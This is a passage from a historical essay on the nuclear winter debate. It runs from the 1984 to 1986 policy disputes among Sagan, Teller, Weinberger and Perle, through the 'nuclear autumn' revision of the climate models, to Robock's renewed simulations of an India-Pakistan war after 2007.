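Some reviewers of the draft wanted the committee to leave out numerical estimates. They warned that readers would misuse even heavily qualified numbers, and argued that the only valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects of a nuclear war on the atmosphere. The committee disagreed. It thought that, with so many lives at stake, it might be unwise to wait for a strong scientific case before publishing tentative results, and that people might take a report without conclusions as a refutation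 of nuclear winter. Putting numbers on each step also showed which unknowns mattered most, and therefore where research money should go.

The committee also pointed out that a better understanding of early washout might show that the damage would be smaller than its estimate, but that the same gaps in knowledge meant a war could have darker and longer-lasting effects. The Council's own 1975 report on the worldwide effects of nuclear war was a warning, because it had not recognised the importance of fires and smoke at all.

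### Teller's doubts

In an article in *Nature* in August 1984, shortly before he testified on the same panel as Sagan, Teller argued that the same unknowns gave good reason to doubt a climatic catastrophe, though he did not rule one out. He said nobody knew how much smoke the fires would make or how the weather would affect it. He also objected to scientists who used speculative theories of worldwide destruction to argue for a particular policy.

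Teller argued partly from history. People had once expected radioactive fallout and the loss of the ozone layer to be global catastrophes, and he held that both had turned out to be minor beside the immediate damage of a war. This is a fair reason to be wary of a similar new claim, but the ozone example supports him less clearly than he suggested. The Council's committee still expected a substantial loss of ozone over the Northern Hemisphere in its 6,500-megaton war, with half of the loss remaining after about two years. Teller's doubts were also not the settled view of his own laboratory. According to Portside (2024), an internal study there in 1983 had found that a full-scale war could cool continents by up to 30 °C.

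### The Defense Department's reading of the science

Congress had ordered the Defense Department to assess the science of nuclear winter and its consequences for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, responded in March 1985 with *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985). He accepted the basic mechanism, writing that agreement was fairly general that a major attack could lead to fires, smoke and then cooling, much as the theory described, but he disputed the numbers.

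He thought the mass of smoke was probably the most uncertain of them. Every target has its own buildings, weather and season, but TTAPS had used averages. To show how far averages could mislead, he cited an unpublished study by Small and Bush, which assessed 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities one by one. It found less smoke than TTAPS had assumed for such fires, by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January. This comparison covers only wildfires. TTAPS had attributed more than half of its smoke to burning cities, and that smoke would remain even if wildfires produced none.

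Weinberger found that dust was hardly better understood than smoke. Most of the old atmospheric tests either took place over the wrong kind of ground or lacked the measurements now needed, and estimates of the finest dust were uncertain by about a factor of ten. He also noted that TTAPS spread the smoke over the whole hemisphere on the first day, which made the average temperature fall much faster than in a more realistic model with the same smoke.

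The first results from the government's own three-dimensional models only partly supported the sceptics. They suggested that rain would remove a good deal of smoke from the lower atmosphere as it spread. But they also suggested that sunlight would heat the remaining smoke and make it rise, so that it would last longer and its initial height would matter less.

Weinberger had "very little confidence" that anyone would soon be able to predict how dark and cold it would get, how long this would last or how large a war would cause it. He quoted a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, which thought that existing knowledge did not rule out "no long-term climatic effects" any more than it ruled out months of freezing temperatures.

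Weinberger described all this as consistent with the Council's report. Both reports called the effects uncertain, but the task force gave mild and severe outcomes equal weight, while the Council's committee chose middling values for its inputs wherever it could and found severe effects. A mild outcome would have required at least one input to lie near the favourable end of its range. Weinberger conceded that even the milder effects might threaten human survival on a scale similar to the other horrors of nuclear war.

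### Accepting the possibility and keeping the strategy

Others in the administration defended its policy without relying on doubts about the science. The National Security Archive (2022) published a chart from a February 1984 Defense Nuclear Agency briefing that used the phrase "atmospheric trauma" for the cooling, and reports that President Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible". Weinberger himself wrote that the possibility of climatic effects strengthened the basic aim of American policy, preventing nuclear war. He then reviewed that policy and found every part sound.

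He rejected Sagan's hope that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain an attacker. He argued that the United States had to deter every attack the Soviet Union might consider, and could not be confident that Soviet leaders would expect each one to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan's own scenario of a war limited to missile silos supports this point, because it produced comparatively mild cooling, and a leader planning a still smaller attack would have even less to fear.

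The Council's committee took a middle position. It said a country that used nuclear weapons first might face major additional risks, even if the other side's retaliation was somehow limited. It did not claim, as Sagan had, that a first strike would be suicide.

Weinberger also argued that existing policy already reduced the danger. Over about 20 years the United States had cut its number of weapons by some 30 percent and their total yield by almost three-quarters. He said it did not target civilians, was building more accurate weapons that needed less yield, and had prepared options for keeping a war limited. He objected to nuclear winter studies that assumed attacks on cities, saying they misrepresented how American deterrence worked.

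The committee's baseline war weakens this reassurance. Nobody in that scenario aimed at civilians, yet 1,500 megatons exploded in or near large cities because many military and economic targets were there. The committee concluded that the amount of smoke depended more directly on how much of the world's urban area was hit than on the war's total yield. An attack on city centres with a very small part of the arsenals could make nearly as much smoke as the whole baseline war. Smaller yields and a policy of sparing civilians would therefore help only if they also kept explosions away from cities, and Weinberger did not estimate how many American targets were near cities.

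The administration proposed that each side cut its ballistic missile warheads by about a third, to 5,000, which was far above Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 for both sides together. Weinberger admitted that the reductions possible in the near term would probably not make a large war much less destructive. He preferred missile defence, and argued that even a single layer of it might protect the atmosphere better than any cut the Soviet Union would soon accept. He opposed a freeze because it would stop more precise weapons from replacing old, high-yield ones.

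He also left room for later changes. He thought that the burrowing warheads Sagan had rejected might start fewer fires, and that planners might add targeting options to limit smoke. But he worried that the remedies might backfire. Explosions at lower altitudes would burn a smaller area but could create more fallout, possibly enough to outweigh the benefit to the climate, and he thought the department knew too little to choose.

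### Sagan and Perle

Sagan and Richard Perle argued over this report before two House subcommittees on 14 March 1985. Sagan gave it a poor grade and complained of "grave omissions". Congress had asked about biological consequences, but Sagan said the department had not examined the effects on food production, plants, animals and society. Weinberger had written that the climate predictions were too uncertain to support competent conclusions about living things.

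Perle answered that he had not heard "a word of science" from Sagan and wouldn't give his statement even an F. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as calling it "a shallow, demagogic policy pronouncement". Like Wagner the year before, Perle defended the existing strategy by arguing that an effective deterrent was the best assurance that nuclear winter would never happen. Sagan called missile defence a "Maginot Line in the sky", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

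Despite the insults, Perle and Sagan disagreed little about the atmosphere. Perle did not need to dispute the cold and darkness, because his argument was about how to prevent a war. Sagan also argued about prevention, but he considered what would happen if it failed, which Perle did not.

The science also did little to change the views of some of Sagan's allies. Noel Gayler, a retired admiral, and Paul Warnke, who had negotiated arms control for President Carter, both testified in favour of reducing the nuclear danger and said that nuclear winter only strengthened views they already held. If people on both sides could fit the finding into the policies they already preferred, it influenced the debate less than Sagan had hoped.

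The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, regretted in *Nuclear winter: implications for US and Soviet nuclear strategy* that the subject had become political. It expected further study to produce both confirmations and contradictions of TTAPS without necessarily settling the matter, and feared that the political atmosphere would interfere with sober thought about policy.

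### Soviet science and Soviet propaganda

The administration also told Congress that Moscow was exploiting the idea. Leon Gouré, a specialist on Soviet civil defence, testified about this, though secondary accounts disagree on the date. Weinberger made the charge in detail. He wrote that Soviet scientists claimed to have confirmed nuclear winter independently, but had taken their smoke and dust estimates from other people's worst cases and run them through a borrowed, obsolete American climate model. He also said that they had repeatedly ignored an American request for data from their nuclear tests and large fires, and that when foreign colleagues criticised their exaggerations, they admitted the fault in private but repeated the claims in public.

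Von Hippel, who was sympathetic to the cause, had made the same point about the borrowed smoke estimates. That point does little damage to the theory, which began with Western scientists and which the Council's committee examined without relying on Soviet authority. A government's use of a claim as propaganda does not affect whether cities would burn.

Soviet leaders' motives do matter to deterrence, however. If they regarded the theory only as a useful story, it would not restrain them as Sagan hoped, and an American government that counted on their fear of it would be mistaken. Weinberger wrote that the Soviets had shown no evidence of seeing it as more than a chance for propaganda.

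American intelligence analysts were more careful. Their assessment of December 1984, which The Black Vault later published, drew on foreign scientists and diplomats, media reports and a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. They thought they understood Soviet research fairly well, and they knew what the leaders said in public, but they did not know what the leaders privately believed. They also identified military and political dilemmas that Moscow would face if its leaders took nuclear winter seriously. The assessment did not undermine Weinberger's warning against relying on Soviet fear, but it did not support the view that Soviet leaders felt none.

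Sagan suggested that American and Soviet scientists should study the question together. Perle refused, saying that Soviet scientists mixed politics with their findings. His refusal is hard to reconcile with Weinberger's wish for all the nuclear powers to share an understanding of the effects, and with Weinberger's complaint that the Soviets had withheld their data.

### What the Pentagon's consultants and the auditors found

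The Defense Nuclear Agency paid the Palomar Corporation, a consulting firm, for a yearlong study of what nuclear winter might mean for security. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*, the consultants found that American planners did not consider how much smoke and dust a given target or warhead would produce. The study's findings, which did not represent official policy, are in tension with Weinberger's conclusion that the basics remained sound.

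The consultants thought nuclear winter could make a massive first strike less attractive. But it could make an attack on the enemy's command centres more attractive, because such an attack needs far fewer warheads than one on missile silos and would raise less smoke and dust. Threats of limited nuclear attack, part of American deterrence, might lose credibility if carrying them out could endanger the United States even if no warhead exploded on its soil. Smaller missiles with one low-yield warhead might prove more useful than the MX, a large missile with ten.

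Smoke in the upper atmosphere could also blind the sensors of the missile defence in which Weinberger had placed his hopes. The consultants warned that evacuating cities, as existing plans required, might not improve people's long-term chances of survival, since they would need food, fuel and shelter for months. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which was responsible for civil defence, had told Weinberger that changing its plans before the science was clearer would be impractical. Its spokesman conceded to the newspaper that the agency had not examined the long-range implications.

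The consultants also said that if only a very large war could cause a nuclear winter, the immediate destruction would be so great that planners could largely ignore the climate. The theory's importance for strategy thus depended heavily on how large a war it would take to cause one, and Sagan's evidence was weakest on that point.

In March 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, gave lawmakers its own review, *Nuclear Winter* (General Accounting Office, 1986). It called the theory plausible, with "numerous uncertainties" about how a war would be fought, how cities would burn and how well computers could model the result. It expected uncertainty about how a war would be fought to remain, because nobody can know the targets, the weapons or the weather in advance. It also criticised the administration's new research programme, which linked work at several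 government laboratories, for lacking the necessary controls between agencies. It found no consensus on what nuclear winter meant for defence policy and recommended further analysis.

### Does uncertainty favour waiting?

Wagner's case for staying with deterrence is easiest to test by separating the chance of a war from the harm it would do. Call the yearly chance of a major nuclear war p, the immediate harm D, the chance that such a war brings on nuclear winter q, and the additional harm from the winter W. The harm to expect each year is then

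expected harm = p × (D + q × W)

Wagner and Perle wanted to keep p small. Sagan wanted to reduce q by shrinking the arsenals, and thought this would not raise p. The administration's reply is strongest if cuts would raise p, since that would make every kind of harm more likely, including the blast and fallout that nobody disputes.

The rise in the chance of war that would cancel the benefit of cuts depends on q. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear winter would do four times as much harm as the war itself, and that deep cuts would reduce q by a factor of ten. If q starts at 50 percent, the bracket falls from 3 to 1.2 (taking D as 1), and cuts are worth making unless they multiply the chance of war by more than 2.5. If q starts at 10 percent, the bracket falls from 1.4 to 1.04, and a rise of about a third in the chance of war cancels the benefit. This calculation leaves out the immediate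 deaths that a smaller war would avoid, which would strengthen the case for cuts.

Uncertainty about q therefore does not justify treating it as zero. That uncertainty still leaves the choice open, because nobody had measured how the chance of war depends on the number of weapons either. Weinberger argued that dramatic cuts by the United States alone would increase the risk of attack. But Sagan had proposed that both countries cut together, and Weinberger also said he wanted mutual reductions. They disagreed about how far to cut, and on that question the administration's confidence about deterrence had no better experimental support than Sagan's threshold.

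Waiting makes most sense when the answer will arrive soon and an early decision would be hard to undo. Wagner expected the answer to arrive slowly, which weakens the case for waiting that his other points supported. Progress has largely been as slow as he expected. In 2023 a committee of the National Academies wrote in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* that many details about soot from nuclear explosions remained uncertain, and that to its knowledge the US government had not studied the subject extensively. The delay came partly from the difficulty of the problem and partly from the government's choice to do little research. The Defense Department's research budget for nuclear winter was $400,000 in 1983 and had risen to only $1.5 million by 1985.

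Some measures were also much riskier than others. Deep cuts in the arsenals were a major decision that depended on Soviet agreement, and Weinberger's example of lower explosions and heavier fallout shows that a hasty technical fix could make matters worse. Finding out which American targets would produce the most smoke required no treaty and left every weapon in place, and officials could have started in 1984 without deciding whether Sagan was right.

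## The revision toward nuclear autumn, 1984 to 1990

From 1984, several groups replaced the single-column model used in TTAPS with general circulation models, which divide the whole atmosphere into boxes and calculate the wind, temperature and moisture in each box over time. Most of the additions made the land cool less than TTAPS had calculated, but one made the smoke stay in the atmosphere much longer.

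### Why the land cooled less

The oceans made the largest difference, because winds carry the mild air above them inland. In *Atmospheric Effects of Nuclear War Aerosols in General Circulation Model Simulations*, Thompson, Ramaswamy and Covey (1987) compared single-column models with their own global model, built at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado. For similar smoke, land cooled by 30 to 40 °C in the single-column models. It cooled by 15 to 20 °C in the global model, before they counted the heat that the smoke sends down to the ground.

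Real smoke would also begin as separate clouds over the burning cities, not as the even layer that TTAPS assumed, and the gaps between clouds would let in more light. An even layer with an optical depth of 2 lets through e^(−2), or about 14 percent, of an overhead beam. If winds gathered the same smoke over half the area, its optical depth there would be 4 and almost no light would get through, but the clear half would get full sun, so the average would be 51 percent.

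Any benefit from patchy smoke would be temporary. Levi and Rothman printed maps from a simulation at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory that followed 150 Tg of smoke for 20 days. The smoke was released at five points, two in the United States, one in Europe and two in the Soviet Union. In a similar simulation at the Los Alamos laboratory, winds had spread the smoke fairly evenly around the hemisphere by the 20th day. Until then, people under the thickest clouds would be colder than the average.

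The new models could also simulate wars in different seasons, which mattered because smoke blocks far more sunlight in July than in January.

The earliest global models left out some effects that TTAPS had included. They treated smoke as a perfect absorber of sunlight and completely transparent to infrared. Real smoke scatters some sunlight back to space. It also absorbs a little of the infrared radiation rising from the ground and sends part of it back down. When Thompson and colleagues added the infrared effect to their model, the July cooling in the middle latitudes shrank by about 4 °C, or about a quarter. A correction of that size would be minor in a single-column model that cools the land by 40 °C.

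### Smoke that heats itself

An important weakness of the first global simulations was that the smoke could not move. Covey, Schneider and Thompson (1984), in *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear war*, placed an even belt of smoke around the Northern Hemisphere with an optical depth of 3, enough to stop 95 percent of an overhead beam, and held it there for one to three weeks. The heated smoke could change the winds, but neither wind nor rain could remove it. Temperatures deep inside the continents fell well below freezing within days, whatever the season. The model's oceans did not prevent a deep freeze under smoke that thick, but the thickness and duration of the smoke were assumptions.

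Robert Malone's group at Los Alamos used a model in which simulated winds carried the smoke and simulated rainfall removed it. Malone (1985) presented the work, *Atmospheric Perturbations of Large-Scale Nuclear War*, at an Institute of Medicine symposium in September 1985. The group released 170 Tg of smoke over the United States, Europe and the western Soviet Union during one simulated week, half of it in the first two days. In some runs the smoke started between 2 and 5 kilometres up, and in others it was spread evenly from the ground to 9 kilometres.

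For comparison, the group ran the model again with a "passive tracer", an imaginary substance that moves and rains out like smoke but does not absorb sunlight. The tracer stayed in the air for about a week, as ordinary particles do, which showed that the model handled rain reasonably well in a normal atmosphere.

The smoke behaved very differently because sunlight heated it, and some of it rose out of reach of the rain. The heating also made the air above the smoke's lower edge 50 to 80 °C warmer than normal and lowered the tropopause, the boundary between the weather layer and the stratosphere, from its usual 10 to 12 kilometres to about 5. Rain formed only below the new boundary, while most of the remaining smoke was above it.

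Rain still removed much of the smoke during the first two weeks, before these changes had fully developed. After 40 days, about a third of the July smoke remained and was disappearing only slowly. If the smoke had a lifetime of one week, only 1 or 2 percent would have remained after a month. In January, with less sunlight to drive the process, between 5 and 15 percent remained after six weeks, depending on the smoke's starting height. The group reported in its *Science* article, *Influence of solar heating and precipitation scavenging on the simulated lifetime*, that the remaining smoke lasted much longer than earlier models had assumed. In 1986, Malone and colleagues inferred that nuclear winter would last longer, especially after a war in July.

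The smoke also rose in the Colorado model. Fifteen days after a simulated July war, 28 percent of it was above 10 kilometres, compared with 6 percent when the smoke was treated as transparent.

Research on rain from the fires' own clouds supported the same conclusion. Earlier studies had assumed that this black rain would remove a quarter to a half of the smoke from cities. Muench, Banta and colleagues (1988), in *An Assessment of Global Atmospheric Effects of a Major Nuclear Conflict*, a review for the US Air Force, simulated the storm clouds over a burning city in five runs of a detailed cloud model. In most runs, rain immediately removed less than 5 percent of the smoke. Five runs of one model were not conclusive, but if they were right, earlier studies had underestimated how much smoke would stay in the air.

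### The cooling figures side by side

Scientists and reporters often compared cooling figures that measured different things, so the table lists each figure with the area it covers. The TTAPS figures use year-round average sunlight. The range comes from Levi and Rothman, who report a cooling of about 30 °C in the first 20 days and a maximum of about 35 °C.

| Study | Smoke | What the figure covers | Cooling |
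|---|---|---|---|
| TTAPS (1983), baseline war | About 225 Tg, plus dust | Average for a planet of land only | 30 to 35 °C |
| TTAPS, after its authors' rough correction for oceans | The same | Continental interiors | 21 to 25 °C |
| | | Coasts | 9 to 11 °C |
| Covey and colleagues (1984) | Fixed belt, optical depth 3 | Continental interiors, any season | To well below freezing |
| Malone (1985) | 170 Tg in July | Large parts of continental interiors, end of first week | 15 °C or more |
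| | | Northern mid-latitude continents, sixth week | 5 to 15 °C |
| Thompson and colleagues (1987) | 180 Tg in July | All land from 50 to 70° north, days 5 to 15 | 13 to 14 °C |
| | | All land from 30 to 50° north, days 5 to 15 | 10 to 13 °C |
| | | All land from 10 to 30° north, days 5 to 15 | 4 to 9 °C |

None of these figures is a global average. Thompson and colleagues held the sea surface at its normal July temperature, so an average over the whole Earth would have been far smaller than their 10 to 13 °C. That range is therefore not comparable to the global average of 1.25 °C that Robock and colleagues later calculated for a regional war.

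The revision also looks smaller when the figures cover the same places. The estimated cooling fell from 35 °C to 12 °C, but the first figure describes a planet without seas and the second averages coasts with interiors. For continental interiors, the corrected TTAPS figure was 21 to 25 °C, and Malone found 15 °C or more while the smoke was thickest. These figures are still lower than 35 °C, but they lie within the range of 10 to 25 °C that the National Research Council had given in 1984 for a summer war.

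The amount and colour of the smoke could affect the predicted cooling as much as the choice of climate model. By the mid-1980s, some researchers thought a war would produce less smoke than the Council's 180 Tg, but with more soot in it. Thompson and colleagues simulated roughly a third as much smoke, but much blacker, starting in the lowest 7 kilometres of the atmosphere. Land from 50 to 70° north cooled by about 16 °C, compared with about 14 °C under the larger amount of ordinary smoke, so a lower estimate of smoke mass did not by itself mean a milder winter.

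### The international assessment of 1985

While the American groups were improving their models, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of the International Council of Scientific Unions, reviewed the whole subject. Its study took three years and involved hundreds of scientists from about 20 countries. They announced their conclusions in September 1985 and published two volumes, one on physical effects and one on ecology and farming.

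Most of the people who knew the subject best had worked on one side of it or the other, which bears on how independent the first volume was. Pittock's co-authors on *Executive Summary of Volume I* included Turco and Ackerman from the TTAPS group, Crutzen, who had first asked about the smoke, and Michael MacCracken of Livermore, whose global models gave milder results.

SCOPE sought a "middle ground" between minimum and worst-case assumptions that would cover, with reasonable probability, the climatic effects of a major war. Sagan, by contrast, had deliberately left out the moderating effect of winds. Even with its middle-ground assumptions, SCOPE concluded that the risks of unprecedented consequences were great for non-combatant and combatant countries alike.

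The finding depended more on food than on the depth of the cold. Sagan (1986), in *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, drew attention to a calculation in the second volume. If every country had to live on its own farming, without imported fertiliser, pesticide, seed or fuel, the Earth could support only about a tenth of its population, or some hundreds of millions of people. If people had to live on wild plants and animals, it could support perhaps 50 million. The estimates exclude deaths from blast, radiation and cold. They are limits for a world in which trade and modern farming have stopped completely, and SCOPE did not say that a war would cause this. But countries far from the fighting could lose their supplies even if the models had overestimated the cooling.

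A few degrees of cooling could also ruin a harvest. Both SCOPE and the Royal Society of Canada, which published its own assessment in 1985, found that a drop of 2 or 3 °C during the growing season would do little harm to Canadian wheat and barley, but that one more degree would make them fail altogether. Even the smallest July figure in the table, for the subtropics, is larger than that.

### What Thompson and Schneider gave up

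Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, had co-written with a third scientist the 1984 paper that projected continental interiors freezing within days. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they told readers of *Foreign Affairs*, the journal that had published Sagan's policy argument, that the forecast had changed. They based this on their own global simulations, and they could hardly be dismissed as longtime opponents of the theory.

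Thompson and Schneider no longer thought the science supported the threshold on which Sagan had based his arms control target, and Martin notes that other researchers also discounted or qualified the idea of a sharp threshold. The Los Alamos work partly supports the idea. In Malone's model, small amounts of smoke hardly disturbed the atmosphere and rained out quickly, while larger amounts heated the air and rose, which protected them from the rain. The share of smoke that survived grew with the amount released, up to about 170 Tg, and then levelled off. The effects of a war could therefore grow faster than the amount of smoke over part of the range. But the growth was gradual, and nobody could derive a safe number of warheads from it.

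They also stopped treating human extinction as a likely result and judged its probability vanishingly low. The case for extinction had always been weaker than the case for cold. Martin points out that the biologists' paper of 1983 applied the land temperatures from TTAPS to the whole globe, assumed a severe war of 10,000 megatons, and raised extinction only in its summary and conclusion, without explaining how everybody would die. Martin's counterexample was Tasmania, an island in the Southern Hemisphere with plenty of hydroelectric power and enough sheep to help feed its small population through a failed harvest.

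Thompson and Schneider continued to warn of famine far from the war. The milder cooling they projected was still enough to damage crops in countries that no bomb had hit, where more people might be at risk than in the countries at war. They objected when others read their article as rejecting the basic points about nuclear winter.

The phrase "nuclear autumn" comes from this reappraisal, in which Thompson and Schneider thought the likely effects resembled autumn more than winter. Iowa's day-and-night average temperature in July is about 23 °C. A 12 °C drop after a summer war would lower it to 11 °C, which is normal there in October.

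In December 1986, CBS simplified the idea for its viewers, reporting that according to some scientists the aftermath would be less a nuclear winter than a "nuclear fall, severe, but survivable". Retro Report, which makes documentaries about old news stories, later used the broadcast in a film. In it, MacCracken recalled that scientists using global models "didn't get anything like the result that Sagan was getting".

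That memory exaggerates the gap in 1983. Muench and colleagues quote a paper that MacCracken wrote for a seminar in Sicily in August 1983. He wrote that interiors covered by smoke might cool by "a few tens of degrees Celsius", with much less cooling near coasts, and that a summer war would bring dark, nearly winter-like conditions to the middle latitudes. MacCracken had described the role of the oceans and the season correctly from the beginning, but the cooling he expected was not so different from Sagan's.

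### Sagan's answer

Sagan did not accept that the estimates had changed much. In a talk at the Institute of Medicine symposium in September 1985, and in a note to the version printed in 1986, he said that most estimates of continental cooling after a large summer war had stayed at about 10 to 25 °C since the original TTAPS paper. Lynn Anspaugh, another contributor to the symposium, had criticised the TTAPS group for presenting separate calculations for land and sea. Sagan replied that the paper had given the amount to subtract for the oceans.

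He was right about the paper. Reducing the TTAPS cooling by 30 percent for interiors and 70 percent for coasts gives the range he stated, to within a degree. But in July 1984 he had told the Joint Economic Committee that continental interiors would cool by over 30 °C, which did not include the correction. A member of Congress who heard that number and later read 10 to 25 °C would reasonably conclude that the scientists had changed their minds.

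Sagan repeated the biologists' cautious wording on extinction. That wording is compatible with Thompson and Schneider's view, because an event can be extremely improbable and still impossible to exclude. Sagan gave even a small chance of extinction great weight because of the number of future lives he thought were at stake.

He also named duration as perhaps the greatest remaining uncertainty. The Los Alamos work suggested that heated smoke would last longer, but chemical reactions high in the atmosphere might gradually destroy the soot and let more light through. Sagan argued against waiting for certainty by comparing it to Russian roulette, where not knowing how many cartridges are in the revolver is no reason to pull the trigger. The comparison works against starting a nuclear war, which nobody in the debate favoured. It is less helpful for deciding how many weapons to keep, because that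 decision requires weighing the chance of harm against the risks of each alternative.

### Whether "autumn" was a fair description

"Autumn" was a fair summary of the temperatures. In the Colorado model, the average July cooling over land between 30 and 50° north lowered summer temperatures to roughly those of October, well above those of January. This was an important correction for readers who had pictured a frozen planet, with the ground frozen a metre deep everywhere.

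However, Thompson and colleagues averaged over wide bands of land and over days 5 to 15, so their figure reveals little about the coldest places or nights. A brief frost can kill a crop that would have survived the average temperature. Autumn temperatures are also more harmful in July, when crops are still in the field, than in October, after the harvest. Sagan had earlier estimated that a drop of 12 to 15 °C would end American wheat and corn production. The cooling in the model was close to that, and the Canadian figures suggest that much less would be enough. "Severe, but survivable" might describe the weather in a rich country with full grain stores, but not in a poor one that relied on imported food.

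The word "autumn" also implied that the cold would end, but no model of the time could reliably show when. Thompson and colleagues ran their model in a perpetual July with the sea surface fixed, so the oceans could not cool and then slow the recovery. They described their method of moving smoke as good enough for simulations of a few weeks and warned that it probably removed smoke from the stratosphere too quickly. Their results therefore covered only the opening weeks. Robock and Toon later cited the same weaknesses, in modeling the lofting of smoke and the slow recovery of the oceans, as the reason that "nuclear autumn" had been a mistaken impression.

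Neither "nuclear winter" nor "nuclear autumn" describes the effects of a winter war well. In Malone's model, a January war cooled parts of the northern continents to 5 to 15 °C below normal during the first few weeks, and temperatures then recovered faster than after a July war.

The milder models did not all agree either. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) classed Malone's results and a 1985 simulation by Thompson as consistent with the early predictions, and the 1984 paper by Covey and colleagues as less severe. That sorting is debatable, since the 1984 paper predicted freezing in continental interiors, but it shows that predictions did not simply shift from winter to autumn as the models improved.

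### Agreement by 1988 and the retreat of 1990

Muench and colleagues, writing for the Air Force in 1988, reported that newer studies found smaller temperature drops for a given amount of soot than the first studies had. They said the newer studies also showed with more certainty that a war would make life harder for survivors for long periods, in areas far from the fighting. This judgement carries some weight because the Air Force had no interest in exaggerating the finding.

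Turco's *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War* had already listed reviews by the National Research Council, the Royal Society of Canada and SCOPE as important ones since late 1984. Another followed in 1988, the United Nations' *Study on the climatic and other global effects of nuclear war*, which the General Assembly had requested from a group of experts. In a 1989 letter to *The Scientist*, Thomas Malone wrote that the United Nations had accepted the study without dissent and that the ideological debate was therefore over. But a vote among governments could not settle the scientific question of how dark the smoke would be. Fellman's *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*, published in the same newspaper that year, reported that the theory was making a comeback in a version "far from being a Halloween horror story".

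In January 1990 the five TTAPS authors published a new review in *Science* that predicted a less severe drop in temperature than they had first estimated. Browne (1990) reported the change in The New York Times under the headline *Nuclear winter theorists pull back*. After seven years of work with global models, they were much closer to their critics' position, though they still expected a large war to cause serious cooling.

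Browne also listed what remained uncertain: how much material in the targets would burn, when the war would take place, how smoke and dust would move through the atmosphere, and how dark the soot would make it. Better climate models could help predict how the smoke would move, but not how much fuel a city holds or how black its smoke is. By then, few people were still studying these questions. According to Scouras and colleagues, the number of studies and policy papers had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, and publication stopped in 1994 for more than a decade.

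## The return of severe estimates since 2007

Research on nuclear winter resumed because of India and Pakistan. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and Brian Toon of the TTAPS group had moved on to other work. But fighting continued in Kashmir, and journalists wondered what a nuclear war there would do. As Robock and colleagues tell it, Toon and Turco led an effort to estimate how much smoke such a war would produce, and Robock's group used the estimates in a modern climate model.

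The group then went back to a war between the superpowers. In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) noted that the phrase "nuclear autumn" had led some people in policy circles to think the theory was exaggerated and disproved. They wanted to see whether the old results would hold in a better model. Stenchikov had already co-written the Soviet study of 1983. In 1984 Robock had used a very simple model to simulate four years of climate, and found that snow and sea ice prolonged the cold even though he assumed that the smoke would clear quickly.

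### What the newer models added

The 2007 papers used ModelE, a NASA climate model that divided the atmosphere into 23 layers up to a height of 80 kilometres, well above the stratosphere. It also included a 13-layer ocean with currents and sea ice, and each run simulated ten years. The Colorado model that predicted freezing continental interiors in 1984 reached 20 kilometres and simulated 20 days. The Los Alamos model reached 32 kilometres and simulated 40 days.

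The extra height matters because smoke cannot rise past the top of a model, so a model that stops at 20 or 32 kilometres removes the smoke too soon. A full ocean matters because it keeps cooling the land after the sunlight returns, an effect Thompson and colleagues could not simulate with a fixed sea surface. Only a simulation covering several years can show when the cold ends.

In ModelE, the soot from a war between the United States and Russia took 4.6 years to fall to about 37 percent of its starting mass. If it kept falling at that rate, the mass left after t years would be

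mass left = starting mass × e^(−t ÷ 4.6)

After ten years, 150 Tg of soot would have shrunk to about 17 Tg, close to the 19 Tg still in the air in the model. If the soot had the one-year lifetime of volcanic particles, less than 0.01 Tg would be left.

Robock's group had tested the model on volcanoes. It reproduced the climate's response to the eruptions of Laki in Iceland in 1783 and Katmai in Alaska in 1912, and its simulated volcanic particles stayed in the stratosphere about as long as measured. These are good tests of how the model handles cooling at the ground and how particles fall out of the stratosphere, but they provide little evidence about how it handles rising soot, because volcanic particles mostly reflect sunlight and hardly warm the air around them.

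### A small war with a long aftermath

The bombs in the modeled India-Pakistan war totaled 1.5 megatons, or about 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals. Toon's team estimated that 1 to 5 Tg of soot would reach the upper troposphere after black rain removed some of it. Robock and colleagues used 5 Tg as their standard case.

The global cooling of 1.25 °C lasted for years, and after a decade the world was still 0.5 °C colder than before the war. By comparison, the Earth had warmed by about 0.7 °C over the previous century. Summers cooled by several degrees over large parts of North America and Eurasia, including most grain-growing regions. Five years after the war, the sunlight reaching the ground was still reduced by 7 watts per square metre, about half the peak reduction. The largest eruption of the twentieth century, Pinatubo in 1991, reduced sunlight by about 4 watts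 per square metre at its peak, and the effect faded within a few years.

Robock and his co-authors did not call this a nuclear winter, but it was a serious change in climate from a war far smaller than any Sagan had described to Congress. It is also hard to reconcile with his idea of a threshold. When the group ran the model with 1 Tg of soot instead of 5, the changes in temperature and rainfall after one year were about a fifth as large. The harm to the climate therefore grew roughly in proportion to the soot, with no safe level below which it disappeared. The headline figure also depends heavily on the amount of smoke, and Toon's team thought 1 Tg was possible too.

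The group also varied the soot's starting height. When they released it low in the atmosphere, rain and other processes removed about half of it within 15 days, and the other half still rose into the stratosphere. But each box in the model measured roughly 440 by 480 kilometres at that latitude, and all the soot went into one column of boxes. Real plumes are much narrower, and the group acknowledged that such a coarse grid might not simulate the rise properly.

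Several other teams have since simulated wars of this size with their own models. Robock and colleagues describe the results, including those of a Livermore study, as very similar, although the laboratories disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to matter. Simulations can also produce similar cooling from the same amount of soot but differ in how long it lasts. When a group led by Francesco Pausata mixed the simulated soot with organic carbon, which burning cities would also emit, the particles grew larger and fell out sooner.

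### The superpower war, simulated twice

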